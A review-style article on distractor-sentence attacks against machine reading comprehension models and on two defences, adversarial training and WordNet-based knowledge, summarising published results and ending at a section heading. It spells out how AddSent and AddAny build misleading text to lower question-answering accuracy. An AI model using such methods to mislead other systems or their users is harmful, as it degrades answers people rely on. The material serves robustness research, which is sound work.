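# Adversarial training and explicit knowledge as defences against distractor sentences in machine reading

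## Machine reading, distractor sentences and the two defences

Machine reading comprehension, or machine reading, is the task of answering a question from an accompanying passage of text. Researchers use it to test how well a computer system understands what it reads. By 2017 the best system on the most popular test scored 84.7 on a scale of 100, against 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, then showed that scoring close to people did not guarantee similar understanding. They ended each passage with an added sentence that was worded much like the question but irrelevant to it, and the average score of sixteen published systems fell by more than half.

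A distractor sentence resembles the question but does not change the correct answer. Researchers have tried two kinds of defence. One is to train the system on passages that contain distractors. The other is to give it explicit knowledge about words, such as the fact that "domestic" and "foreign" are opposites, or rules that use such knowledge. Both raise scores on the attack they were designed to counter. Whether the gain carries over to another attack depends on how different that attack is.

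### Selecting a span and scoring it

Most of the experiments run on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers in the text. This produced 107,785 pairs of question and answer. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The system gets no list of choices and must pick from all the spans in the passage. Neural systems usually do so by estimating, for each word, the probabilities that the answer starts there and that it ends there.

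Two people who agree on an answer may still highlight slightly different words, so the usual score, F1, gives partial credit. Precision (P) is the share of the predicted words that also occur in the reference answer, recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the prediction, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. Punctuation and articles do not count. If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough", two of the four counted words are right, so precision is one half, recall is 1 and F1 is 67. Exact match, a stricter measure, gives this answer 0. When a question has several reference answers, the scorer uses the one that gives the highest F1, then averages over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the others' and found that people reached 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match.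 The disagreements were mostly about where a phrase should begin or end, so even a perfect reader would score below 100.

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most SQuAD answers lie in sentences whose syntax resembles that of the question. A system that looks for the most similar sentence is therefore rarely wrong during training, so training does little to discourage this approach. The simple statistical baseline built by Rajpurkar and colleagues fits this account. It relied largely on matching words and grammatical paths, and it found the right sentence 79.3 percent of the time, but it often missed the exact span within the sentence and reached only 51.0 F1.

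### How AddSent writes a distractor

AddSent, the main attack of Jia and Liang, exploits this tendency by converting the question into a distractor sentence in four steps. Their example begins with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The procedure first alters the question so that a sentence built from it doesn't answer the original. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words linked by relations such as synonym, antonym and broader term. It replaces each name or number with a near neighbour of the same part of speech in GloVe, a collection of word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers learned from a large body of text, and words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign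 television distribution?" If no word changes, the procedure stops and leaves the passage untouched.

The next step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as person, place or abbreviation, and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. If the real answer is a person, the fake one is always "Jeff Dean". The real answer in the ABC example is classed only as a general proper noun, so its fake answer is "Central Park".

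About fifty handwritten grammar rules then merge the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. A question of the form "What X does Y?" becomes "The X of [answer] does Y", which here gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The sentence is odd, but it shares most of its words with the original question and does not mention ABC or domestic television.

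Sentences made this way often contain grammatical errors, so in the last step five crowdworkers independently edit each one. Three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer, leaving up to five versions. AddSent appends each of these to the end of the passage in turn, runs the system under attack, and records the version that produces the worst answer. If no version survives the filter, the system is scored on the original passage, which later caused some confusion about what an AddSent score means.

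The human check seems to have worked. Jia and Liang read 100 of the distractors that had misled one of the systems and found only one that a reader could take as answering the question, and seven with small grammatical errors.

AddOneSent is the milder version. It picks one of the same approved sentences at random and appends it without querying the system, so every system gets the same distractor.

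AddAny ignores grammar and depends much more on access to the system. It starts with ten random common words and improves them one position at a time. At each position it tries twenty random common words and every word of the question, uses the probabilities the system assigns to possible answers to calculate the expected F1, and keeps the word that lowers it the most. The search makes up to six passes over the ten positions, adding four random starting points if the first three passes fail, and stops as soon as the system's most probable answer has an F1 of zero. The output is gibberish, usually with many words from the question. A variant called AddCommon tries only the common words.

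### The results of 2017

Jia and Liang developed the attacks using two neural readers, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and tested them on 1,000 questions sampled from SQuAD's development set. The table gives F1 scores for the single-model version of each reader.

| Attack | Added text | Information taken from the system | Match-LSTM | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 71.4 | 75.5 |
| AddOneSent | One approved sentence, at random | None | 39.0 | 45.7 |
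| AddSent | The most harmful approved sentence | Its answer to each version | 27.3 | 34.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | Answer probabilities, many times | 38.9 | 41.7 |
| AddAny | Ten common or question words | Answer probabilities, many times | 7.6 | 4.8 |

AddAny is the most destructive attack on the list, but its word strings are fitted to one target system. Strings found by attacking the single BiDAF system reduced its score to 4.8, while Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on the same strings. AddSent's sentences transfer far better between systems. Match-LSTM scored 32.7 on sentences chosen to hurt BiDAF, not much above the 27.3 it scored on sentences chosen to hurt Match-LSTM. The grammatical distractors evidently exploit a weakness the systems share.

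Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve systems that they had not used in designing it. Across all sixteen systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the highest score under attack was Mnemonic Reader's 46.6. A high clean score, meaning the score on unaltered passages, gave little protection. The ensemble version of BiDAF, which combines several trained copies, fell from 80.0 to 34.2, while Dynamic Chunk Reader fell from 69.3 to 37.8.

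People did much better. Three crowdworkers answered each question, and their majority vote scored 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 under AddSent and 89.2 under AddOneSent. The AddSent score exaggerates the harm because it takes the worst result over up to five versions of a passage, and a group of people who answer the same question five times will probably make a mistake once even if nothing is added. Jia and Liang therefore treat the 3.4-point drop under AddOneSent as the meaningful one. The comparable machine score, averaged over the sixteen systems under AddOneSent, is 46.6, a drop of almost 29 points.

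Systems and people also made different kinds of errors. When AddSent turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the four main systems took the wrong answer from the distractor 96.6 percent of the time, while people did so only 27.3 percent of the time. The systems resisted the attack best when the passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5 percent shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0 percent of those it got wrong. The systems also did better on short questions, because changing one word in a short question makes it much less similar to the distractor. These patterns are what one would expect from systems that match words, and they suggest that many of the correct answers under attack also came from word matching.

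These systems date from 2017, and later ones were stronger to begin with. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured a score of 60.2 under AddSent for the large version of BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text before it was adapted to SQuAD. Its clean score was 90.6, so the added sentence still lowered its score by about 30 points.

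### Overstability and oversensitivity

AddSent exposes a weakness called overstability, in which a system gives the same answer even though a change of wording has changed the meaning. Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) call this over-confidence in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*. In their example, a passage states that New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s. A system answers "New York" when asked which city in America was the largest in the 1790s, and gives the same answer when asked about Canada, which the passage doesn't mention. A distractor works in the same way, except that the changed wording is in the passage instead of the question, so the system treats a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC.

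Oversensitivity is the reverse, in which a system changes its answer after a rewording that keeps the meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for small rewrites of questions that people would regard as equivalent. When asked "How long is the Rhine?", BiDAF answered "1,230 km", but with a second question mark at the end, it answered "more than 1,050,000". Doubling the question mark made 3 percent of the system's correct answers wrong.

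Attacks on image recognition models have mostly exploited oversensitivity, because an attacker can alter a picture with noise that no person would notice. Jia and Liang observe that this is hard to do with text, since most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They therefore chose to exploit overstability.

A system can have both faults at once, and Zhou and colleagues argue that word vectors encourage both. "America" and "Canada" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors, so swapping one for the other hardly alters what the system computes. "1790s" and "nineties of the 18th century" mean the same thing but have quite different vectors. Making the system more responsive to every difference in wording would help it distinguish "America" from "Canada" but make it worse at recognising that the two date phrases mean the same thing.

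### Two defences

Adversarial training changes the examples from which a system learns and can leave the system itself unchanged. According to Wang and Bansal, SQuAD contains hardly any sentences that resemble the question but fail to answer it, so the remedy is to write such sentences and add them to the training data. The danger is that the system learns to recognise the added sentences by some accidental mark, as happened when Jia and Liang first retrained a system on distractors made by their own procedure. The term also has another meaning, taken from work on images, in which the trainer adds no text but shifts the word vectors slightly in whichever direction most increases the system's error. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) uses this vector method and states that it is not designed to defend against distractors that people helped to write. It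 may still help somewhat, since *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about five F1 points on AddSent and AddOneSent for RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. The two methods have little in common beyond the name, and a result for one is not evidence about the other.

Explicit knowledge integration changes the information or the rules available to the system. In *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang and Jiang (2018) argue that a reading system can use only what the passage and the question contain, whereas a person also knows that "facilitate" is a synonym of "help" and that Brooklyn is a borough. They believe this difference explains why machines need so many training examples and why misleading sentences so easily cause them to make mistakes. The added knowledge usually comes from WordNet,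 and researchers have used it at different points in the system. Wang and Bansal mark each word in the passage or question that has a synonym or antonym in the other, and combine this with adversarial training. Wang and Jiang build the word relations into attention, the part of a neural network that determines which words influence one another. Zhou and colleagues leave the system's internals unchanged and lower the probability of answers from any sentence whose names or adjectives conflict with the question.

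Testing the knowledge defence on AddSent is complicated because the attack takes its antonyms from WordNet, so a system equipped with WordNet uses the same list as the attacker. For those edits, the defence matches the attack more closely than it would match a distractor that a person made up freely. This does not apply to names, which AddSent changes most often and replaces with the help of word vectors.

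### How an attack can be new

A defence that works only against the attack it was built for is of limited use, so most papers on the subject include a test on an unseen attack, one that the defence was neither trained on nor tuned for. Unseen attacks vary widely in how much they differ from the attack the designers knew, and can be grouped into three levels of difference.

The variants closest to AddSent keep its template and change only the details. Jia and Liang made one of these themselves, AddSentMod, which puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". Wang and Bansal added AddSentPrepend, which changes only the position, and AddSentRandom, which inserts the distractor at a random place. To a person, these are all the same trick. A system that has learned to ignore the last sentence of every passage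 will fail on them, so they are good at exposing shortcuts, but passing them shows only that the system can handle AddSent in general.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate several forms of added text on one question, which asks what was missing from phlogiston theory, an abandoned explanation of combustion. The passage says that air played no role in the theory, and BERT correctly answers "Air". An AddSent distractor about the combustion of an engine changes the answer to "engine". An AddAny string that begins "theory ? absent ? week ran we" and ends in "buoyancy" changes it to "buoyancy". So does their own form, AddAnsCtx, which copies the sentence that contains the answer, deletes the answer and appends the remainder. AddAnsCtx contains no altered name, antonym or fake answer, so a defence that relies on detecting one of those would miss it, whether it learned to detect them from examples or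 from a database. Liu and colleagues consider the possible forms innumerable and conclude that writing training examples against each in turn cannot be adequate.

Paraphrasing the question is the alteration furthest from adding distractors, because it requires the opposite behaviour. AddSent, AddAny and AddAnsCtx differ a good deal, but a system does better on all of them by discounting text that looks like the question, whereas a paraphrase requires it to accept text that looks different. If "1790s" in the New York question is rewritten as "nineties of the 18th century", the correct sentence matches the question less closely, but the answer should stay the same. A system that has learned to reject imperfect matches may now reject that sentence. Progress on distractors could therefore make a system worse at handling paraphrases, and testing only on added text would not reveal this.

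### Why published AddSent scores differ

Defences are difficult to compare across papers because the same system can have very different AddSent scores depending on who reports them. Majumder, Samant and Durrett (2021), in *Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering*, give 40.9 for the base version of BERT, while Liu and colleagues give 49.9. The clean scores are almost the same, at 89.4 and 88.4 respectively. The robustness gap, which is the clean score minus the score under attack, is therefore 48.5 points using the first pair of scores and 38.5 using the second.

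The explanation probably lies in the questions for which AddSent found no usable distractor. Of the 1,000 sampled questions, 787 have an altered passage and 213 do not. Jia and Liang averaged over all 1,000, counting the 213 in their original form. Majumder and colleagues report a score for the 787 alone. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues convert one figure into the other, so what follows is a calculation made here from the published numbers. If BERT scores 89.4 on the 213 unaltered questions, as it does on clean passages generally, then its score over all 1,000 is

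0.787 × 40.9 + 0.213 × 89.4 = 51.2,

which is close to the 49.9 of Liu and colleagues, who describe their AddSent set as containing 1,000 questions. The remaining point or so is no more than one might expect between two separately trained copies of a system. The calculation assumes that the 213 questions are of average difficulty, which the papers do not establish.

BiDAF provides a second check. Majumder and colleagues report that it scores 21.4 on the altered questions and 72.4 on clean ones, and the same formula gives 32.3. Jia and Liang measured 34.3 in 2017, using a copy of BiDAF whose clean score was about three points higher. The difference between the two protocols again accounts for nearly all of the gap between 21.4 and 34.3.

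Majumder and colleagues also report a third figure, a "Mean" that pools the 787 altered passages with clean versions of all 1,000 questions. BERT's AddSent score on this measure is 68.0. The way the data is distributed makes such differences easy to produce. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists 1,787 entries for AddOneSent, which are the 1,000 originals plus 787 altered passages. The AddSent file has 3,560 entries because it holds every approved version of each distractor. A script that averaged over all its rows would skip the step that makes AddSent severe, which is choosing the worst version for each question. The same BERT can thus score about 41, 51 or 68 under AddSent without any change in its answers, and a gap of ten points between two papers may have nothing to do with their defences. Comparisons are safest between systems that the same authors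 scored in the same way.

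## Training on varied distractors, with and without WordNet features

### Retraining on AddSent's own sentences

In the paper that introduced the attack, Jia and Liang also tried the obvious remedy, which is to include distractors in the training data. Paying crowdworkers to correct a distractor for every SQuAD training question would have cost too much, so they ran only the automatic steps of AddSent and left the errors in the resulting sentences. They generated one sentence for each training example, combined the altered passages with the originals, and trained BiDAF from scratch on the combined set. For comparison, they trained a second BiDAF model on the originals alone.

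The retrained copy scored 70.4 under AddSent, against 34.8 for the ordinary copy, and its clean score was only slightly lower, at 75.1 against 75.8. Most of its advantage disappeared when Jia and Liang tested both copies on AddSentMod, which moves the distractor to the front and changes the fake answers. The retrained copy scored 39.2 and the ordinary copy 34.3, a gap of 4.9 points compared with 35.6 on AddSent.

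Two regularities in the training data could explain this. The distractor came last in every altered passage, so the last sentence never held the answer. The fake answers also came from AddSent's fixed list, so "Jeff Dean" appeared repeatedly in distractors. A system that learns either regularity can avoid the distractor without comparing it with the question, and Jia and Liang suspected that the retrained copy relied on both.

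The system probably learned to avoid taking answers from a last sentence only when it had some other sign of being a distractor, such as a familiar fake answer or a close resemblance to the question. It cannot have ignored every last sentence. Its training set still included the original passages, where the last sentence sometimes holds the answer, and a system that never took answers from it would have lost much more than 0.7 points on clean passages.

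Later experiments confirm that systems of this kind learn positions very easily. In an experiment without distractors, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020, *Look at the First Sentence*) trained systems only on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, then tested them on the whole development set. BiDAF scored 27.9 and BERT 37.5, compared with 70.5 and 85.1 after training on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The restricted BERT scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.1 when it was elsewhere. Shuffling the sentences within the same training passages raised the two systems' scores to 65.2 and 81.9. Since shuffling teaches a system nothing new about language, most of the loss must have come from position.

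Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, suspected the same shortcut after using far fewer distractors. They took a BiDAF system already trained on SQuAD and trained it further on a few of Jia and Liang's altered passages. Four hundred passages closed more than 60 percent of the robustness gap, but the clean score fell by about 7 percent. They argue that if SQuAD merely lacked such examples, the system should have improved on distractors without getting worse on ordinary passages. The drop suggests that the new examples contain a regularity that contradicts the old ones, which they think is probably the distractor's fixed place at the end of the passage. The further training used only altered passages, which may be why the clean score fell more than it did in Jia and Liang's mixed training.

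### How AddSentDiverse varies the distractors

Wang and Bansal designed AddSentDiverse to remove both regularities. Like AddSent, it alters the question and turns it into a statement, but it inserts the statement at a random point in the passage. It also picks the fake answer at random from all the answers in SQuAD's training data that have the same type as the real one. If the real answer is a place, the fake one can be any place in that set, whereas AddSent would always use "Chicago". A system can no longer reject a fake answer just by recognising it, because the same answer is correct for another question in the data.

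In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, Maharana and Bansal (2020) give "D-Day is located in the country of Sri Lanka" as an example of a distractor generated for the question "In what country is Normandy located?"

Altered passages make up 20 percent of Wang and Bansal's training data, or one for every four originals. Jia and Liang had used about one altered passage for every original. Liu and colleagues, who later trained on Wang and Bansal's set, put its size at about 109,400 examples, compared with 87,500 in SQuAD.

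The system Wang and Bansal trained was also stronger than the original BiDAF, and ranked third among single systems on the SQuAD leaderboard in January 2018. It combines BiDAF with self-attention, which relates the words of the passage to one another, and ELMo, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it.

### Why random placement removes the positional cue

Appending a distractor to a passage doesn't change the probability that the answer is in any given original sentence, but it adds a last sentence that never contains the answer. If the distractor is put first instead, the first sentence never contains the answer. A system can learn either pattern from a few hundred examples.

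Now suppose the distractor is equally likely to go into any of the n + 1 gaps before, between and after the sentences. Of these gaps, k come before sentence k and would push it back one place, while the other n + 1 − k leave it where it was. The probability that the answer ends up in place k is therefore

p′(k) = p(k) × (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) + p(k − 1) × (k − 1)/(n + 1).

If a passage has five sentences and the answer is equally likely to be in any of them, each p(k) is 1/5 and each p′(k) is 1/6. All six positions in the longer passage are then equally likely to hold the answer, so a model cannot use position to tell which sentence is the distractor.

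Real answers are not spread so evenly. Ko and colleagues report that about 32 percent of SQuAD's training answers are in the first sentence. In five-sentence passages with that share, random insertion would lower it only to 27 percent, and no position would drop to zero. Wang and Bansal plotted the answer's position in the actual data, counting from the front and from the back. Random insertion left both distributions almost unchanged, while appending heavily distorted the one counted from the back.

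### Results on four arrangements of the attack

Wang and Bansal trained the same system separately on SQuAD alone, SQuAD with AddSent distractors, and SQuAD with AddSentDiverse distractors. They tested each version on clean passages, AddSent, and three variants of it: AddSentPrepend (distractor first), AddSentRandom (distractor at a random place) and AddSentMod (distractor first, with different fake answers). For all four attacks, they scored each question by its worst result.

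| Training data | Clean | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The result in the middle row matches Jia and Liang's finding, but on a better system. Training on AddSent distractors almost eliminates the effect of AddSent, but the score falls by 28 points when the same distractor moves to the front, and by another five when the fake answers change as well. The version trained this way had not learned to recognise a change of meaning. On AddSentRandom, where it could not use position to identify the distractor, 77 percent of its errors were answers taken from the distractor.

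The system trained on AddSentDiverse has scores within 1.5 points of one another on the four attacks. It scores an average of 24.2 points higher on the three rearranged attacks than the version trained on AddSent distractors, but 2.6 points lower on AddSent itself, where the shortcuts had been useful. On clean passages, it scores 1.16 points lower than the version trained on SQuAD alone.

### Placement and fake answers tested separately

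AddSentDiverse changes two things, so Wang and Bansal also tested each change separately. To test placement, they trained six versions of the system that differed only in where the training distractors went.

| Place of the distractor in training | AddSent (distractor last) | AddSentPrepend (distractor first) |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
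| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |
| Last sentence | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |

Training with the distractor in first or last place protects well against distractors in that place but much less against those at the other end. Wang and Bansal assume that a system learns how far distractors tend to be from both the front and the back of a passage, and combines the two distances to identify likely distractors. SQuAD passages typically have three to seven sentences, so a sixth sentence is usually at or near the end. They therefore predicted that training with the distractor in sixth place would work much better against appended distractors than against prepended ones, and that third place would favour appended distractors only slightly. When they tested this, the differences were 13.3 points for sixth place and 2.7 points for third.

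Training with distractors in the middle of the passage favours neither end, but it works less well than random placement against distractors at either end. The training passages seldom have a distractor at the very beginning or end, so the system is less prepared for one there.

To test the effect of varying the fake answers, Wang and Bansal placed the distractors randomly and compared training on AddSent's fixed list of fake answers with training on answers drawn from the data. They evaluated both models on AddSentPrepend and AddSentMod, two attacks that differ only in their fake answers. The model trained on the fixed list scored 77.37 on AddSentPrepend and 73.65 on AddSentMod, while the model trained on varied answers scored 77.45 and 77.06. Varying the answers in training reduced the difference between the two attacks from 3.7 points to 0.4.

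The distractor's predictable position seems to have done more damage than the fixed list of fake answers. The version with the distractor always last has almost exactly the same scores as the one trained on AddSent, and the version with random placement matches the fixed-list version to within 0.01. The placement tests therefore seem to have used the fixed list throughout, although Wang and Bansal describe them as variations on AddSentDiverse. If so, the AddSentMod score rose from 46.85 with neither change to 73.65 with random placement, and to 77.06 with varied fake answers as well. Random placement would then account for about 27 of the 30 points gained.

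### Why word vectors blur antonyms

The system trained on AddSentDiverse still had a robustness gap of 6.5 points. Wang and Bansal attributed part of the gap to the use of word vectors as input. A system that can no longer rely on position or familiar fake answers has to detect that the distractor is about something else, and word vectors make it hard to distinguish, for example, foreign from domestic television.

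Methods that learn word vectors only from the surrounding words give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. Antonyms share contexts just as synonyms do, so they also get similar vectors. For example, a hotel can be expensive or inexpensive, a coast can be in the east or the west, and the surrounding words rarely show which. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up the nearest neighbours of a few words in GloVe, the collection of word vectors that AddSent uses. The nearest to "east" were "west", "north" and "south". The neighbours of "expensive" included "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

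In *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) tested how well the similarity of ordinary word vectors separates pairs of antonyms from pairs of synonyms. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the vectors scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

This closeness leads to errors in practice. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, studied a related task, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took sentences from the training data and replaced one word to create a contradiction, such as "saxophone" with "electric guitar". They grouped the results by cosine similarity, which measures how close the two words' vectors are and has a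 maximum of 1. One system, which kept its word vectors fixed during training, recognised 46.2 percent of the contradictions when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6, but only 20.2 percent when it was above 0.9.

AddSent's replacements for names and numbers exploit this, because they are large changes to a person and small ones in the vectors.

One way to fix this is to change the vectors themselves. Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted existing vectors to fit lists of antonyms and synonyms from WordNet and a paraphrase database. For each pair of antonyms, their method adds a penalty of max(0, s), where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so the penalty reaches zero once the vectors are at right angles. A second penalty pulls synonyms together, and a third keeps words close to their original neighbours to preserve what the vectors already captured. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours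 of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and the correlation between GloVe similarities and human judgements of similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

Newer language models compute a word's vector from its context, but similarity between vectors is still a poor guide to antonyms. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, cosine similarity barely distinguished antonyms from synonyms. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to sort word pairs into four relations and "unrelated". At each model's best layer, the classifier identified 68 percent of the antonym pairs for Pythia, 73 percent for GPT-2 and 98 percent for Llama. The activations evidently contain information about antonyms that cosine similarity does not reveal, especially in the large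 model. The experiment does not show whether a model uses this information when it answers questions. If it does, a large model has less to gain from a list of antonyms than the reading models of 2018 had.

### Adding WordNet features to the training

Wang and Bansal gave the system two extra yes-or-no inputs for each word and did not change the word vectors. The first indicates whether the other text (the passage for a question word, the question for a passage word) contains a synonym of the word, according to WordNet. The second does the same for antonyms. In the ABC example, "domestic" in the question and "foreign" in the distractor would both receive the antonym mark. The change from "ABC" to "NBC" would not be marked, because the names of two broadcasters are not antonyms.

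The system still has to learn from training that a sentence marked as containing the opposite of a question word probably does not answer the question. Wang and Bansal argue that SQuAD has too few misleading sentences to teach this and that AddSentDiverse supplies them. They therefore trained the system on SQuAD alone and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse, each time with and without the WordNet features.

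| Defence | Clean | AddSent | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.65 | 42.45 | 42.20 |
| WordNet features only | 84.62 | 44.60 | 40.02 |
| Adversarial training only | 83.49 | 76.95 | 6.54 |
| Both | 84.49 | 78.91 | 5.58 |

Adversarial training raises the AddSent score by more than 34 points with or without the WordNet features, while the features add about two points.

The WordNet features add 2.15 points to the AddSent score without adversarial training and 1.96 with it. These results do not support Wang and Bansal's conclusion that the features make the system more robust only when it also trains on distractors. If the two defences were independent, their gains would add up and the combined system would score 79.10. It scores 78.91. Wang and Bansal describe the two systems trained only on SQuAD as performing very similarly, but those systems differ slightly more on AddSent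 than the two adversarially trained systems do.

The defences do interact in the clean score. Without adversarial training, the WordNet features make almost no difference to it (84.65 and 84.62). With adversarial training, they raise it from 83.49 to 84.49, recovering most of the drop that the training caused. Training on distractors may make a system less likely to trust any sentence that closely resembles the question, including some that answer it. The synonym and antonym marks may then give it a better basis for deciding which ones to reject. Wang and Bansal give a similar explanation, that the features allow the system to learn relations between words instead of statistical correlations.

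The results don't justify saying that the features help only in combination with adversarial training. The claim looks somewhat better in proportional terms, since the features remove about 5 percent of the robustness gap without adversarial training and about 15 percent with it. In points, however, they narrow the gap by 2.18 without adversarial training and by only 0.96 with it, because part of the gain in the second case is a general improvement that also raises the clean score.

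Differences this small could also be partly due to chance. Wang and Bansal give one score for each combination, and a neural system's score varies with the random numbers used in its training. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, a later paper from Bansal's group, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained two newer language models, BERT and XLNet, ten times each. The standard deviation on AddSent was 0.57 points for BERT and 1.18 for XLNet, compared with 0.13 and 0.39 on clean passages. Scores vary more on AddSent partly because it includes several distractors for the same question, and a system tends to get them right or wrong together.

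The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, so on AddSent it would be about 0.8 points for a system as stable as BERT and 1.7 for one like XLNet. A two-point gain would be about two and a half standard deviations for BERT and little more than one for XLNet. The one-point gain on clean passages would be more than five for BERT and slightly less than two for XLNet. These figures are only a guide, since they come from different systems and apparently average over every distractor instead of taking the worst for each question. The 34-point gain from adversarial training is too large for variation between runs to explain.

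Wang and Bansal's explanation may still be right, even if their AddSent scores do not demonstrate it. Glockner and colleagues compared ESIM, a system for recognising contradictions, with KIM, an extension of ESIM that uses WordNet. KIM was barely better on the ordinary test, at 88.6 percent against 87.9, but it scored 83.5 percent against 65.6 on sentences with one replaced word, and 86.5 against 70.4 on those that used antonyms. Neither system had trained on adversarial examples. However, their training data consisted of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, so KIM had many opportunities to learn what an antonym implies. SQuAD has no such labels. The comparison suggests that word knowledge can help a great deal when a system can learn how to use it from ordinary training data.

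It also suggests why examples alone are an inefficient way to teach antonyms. ESIM recognised 40.2 percent of the contradictions when the two swapped words had never appeared in a training example of a contradiction, 70.6 percent when they had appeared in one to four such examples, and 98.5 percent when they had appeared in a hundred or more. A system that learns this way needs examples for each pair, whereas a database covers many pairs from the start.

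### The errors that remained

Wang and Bansal examined the errors that the system with both defences still made under AddSent. In 46 cases, a third of the total, it took its answer from the distractor. In another 88, nearly two thirds, it had already been wrong on the original passage, so the attack did not cause those errors. If the test used the same 1,000 questions as Jia and Liang's, the 46 cases lowered the score by at most 4.6 points, which would account for most of the remaining gap of 5.58.

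Most of the 46 distractors either replaced a name or were malformed in a way that made them answer the question. WordNet's antonyms don't help with names, which are what AddSent mainly changes. When Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had misled the BiDAF ensemble, they found a changed name in 75, a changed number or date in 17 and an antonym in 33, with some distractors containing more than one kind of change. Antonym features could therefore help with at most a third of these distractors, which may be why adding the features improved results so little. Wang and Bansal always added synonym and antonym features together, however, so their experiment does not separate the two effects, and some of the gain may come from synonyms.

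Malformed distractors are rare in the test, but one could mislead even a perfect reader, so they cause a growing share of the errors as a system improves.

WordNet also has few antonyms. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it lists only "bad" and "evil" as opposites of "good", compared with 31 synonyms. AddSent cannot expose this weakness because it takes its antonyms from the same list, but if a handwritten distractor replaced "good" with "terrible", the WordNet features would probably not mark the change.

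### How different the attacks were

All four attacks in these experiments use AddSent's template and vary only the distractor's position and the fake answer, which AddSentDiverse also varies in training. The even scores across the four attacks are good evidence that the system no longer depends on those two shortcuts, but not that it would withstand attacks with a different template. The system may still recognise distractors by their style, since the same grammar rules produce all of them. Crowdworkers corrected the test sentences, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Wang and Bansal tested the WordNet features only under AddSent, not under the rearranged versions.

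Maharana and Bansal later tested the same training against more varied attacks. They used RoBERTa and SQuAD 2.0, a version of the dataset that includes questions the passage does not answer, and added one AddSentDiverse example for each original.

| Attack | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 alone | With AddSentDiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 76.52 |
| Answer sentence paraphrased | 71.97 | 77.28 |
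| Question paraphrased | 43.67 | 45.23 |
| Answer sentence removed, distractor added | 77.75 | 70.91 |

The training carries over very well to a second distractor of the same kind, but Liu and colleagues found that it helps much less against other forms of added text. It gives some help when the answer sentence is paraphrased and almost none when the question is. It makes the system worse on the last attack, where the correct response is that the passage has no answer. Maharana and Bansal conclude that a distractor misleads the system more easily once the real answer is gone. AddSentDiverse may encourage this because it leaves the original passage intact, so the system can learn to prefer a sentence that fits better than the distractor without learning to reject the distractor when no better sentence is present.

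## Building WordNet links into the reader's attention

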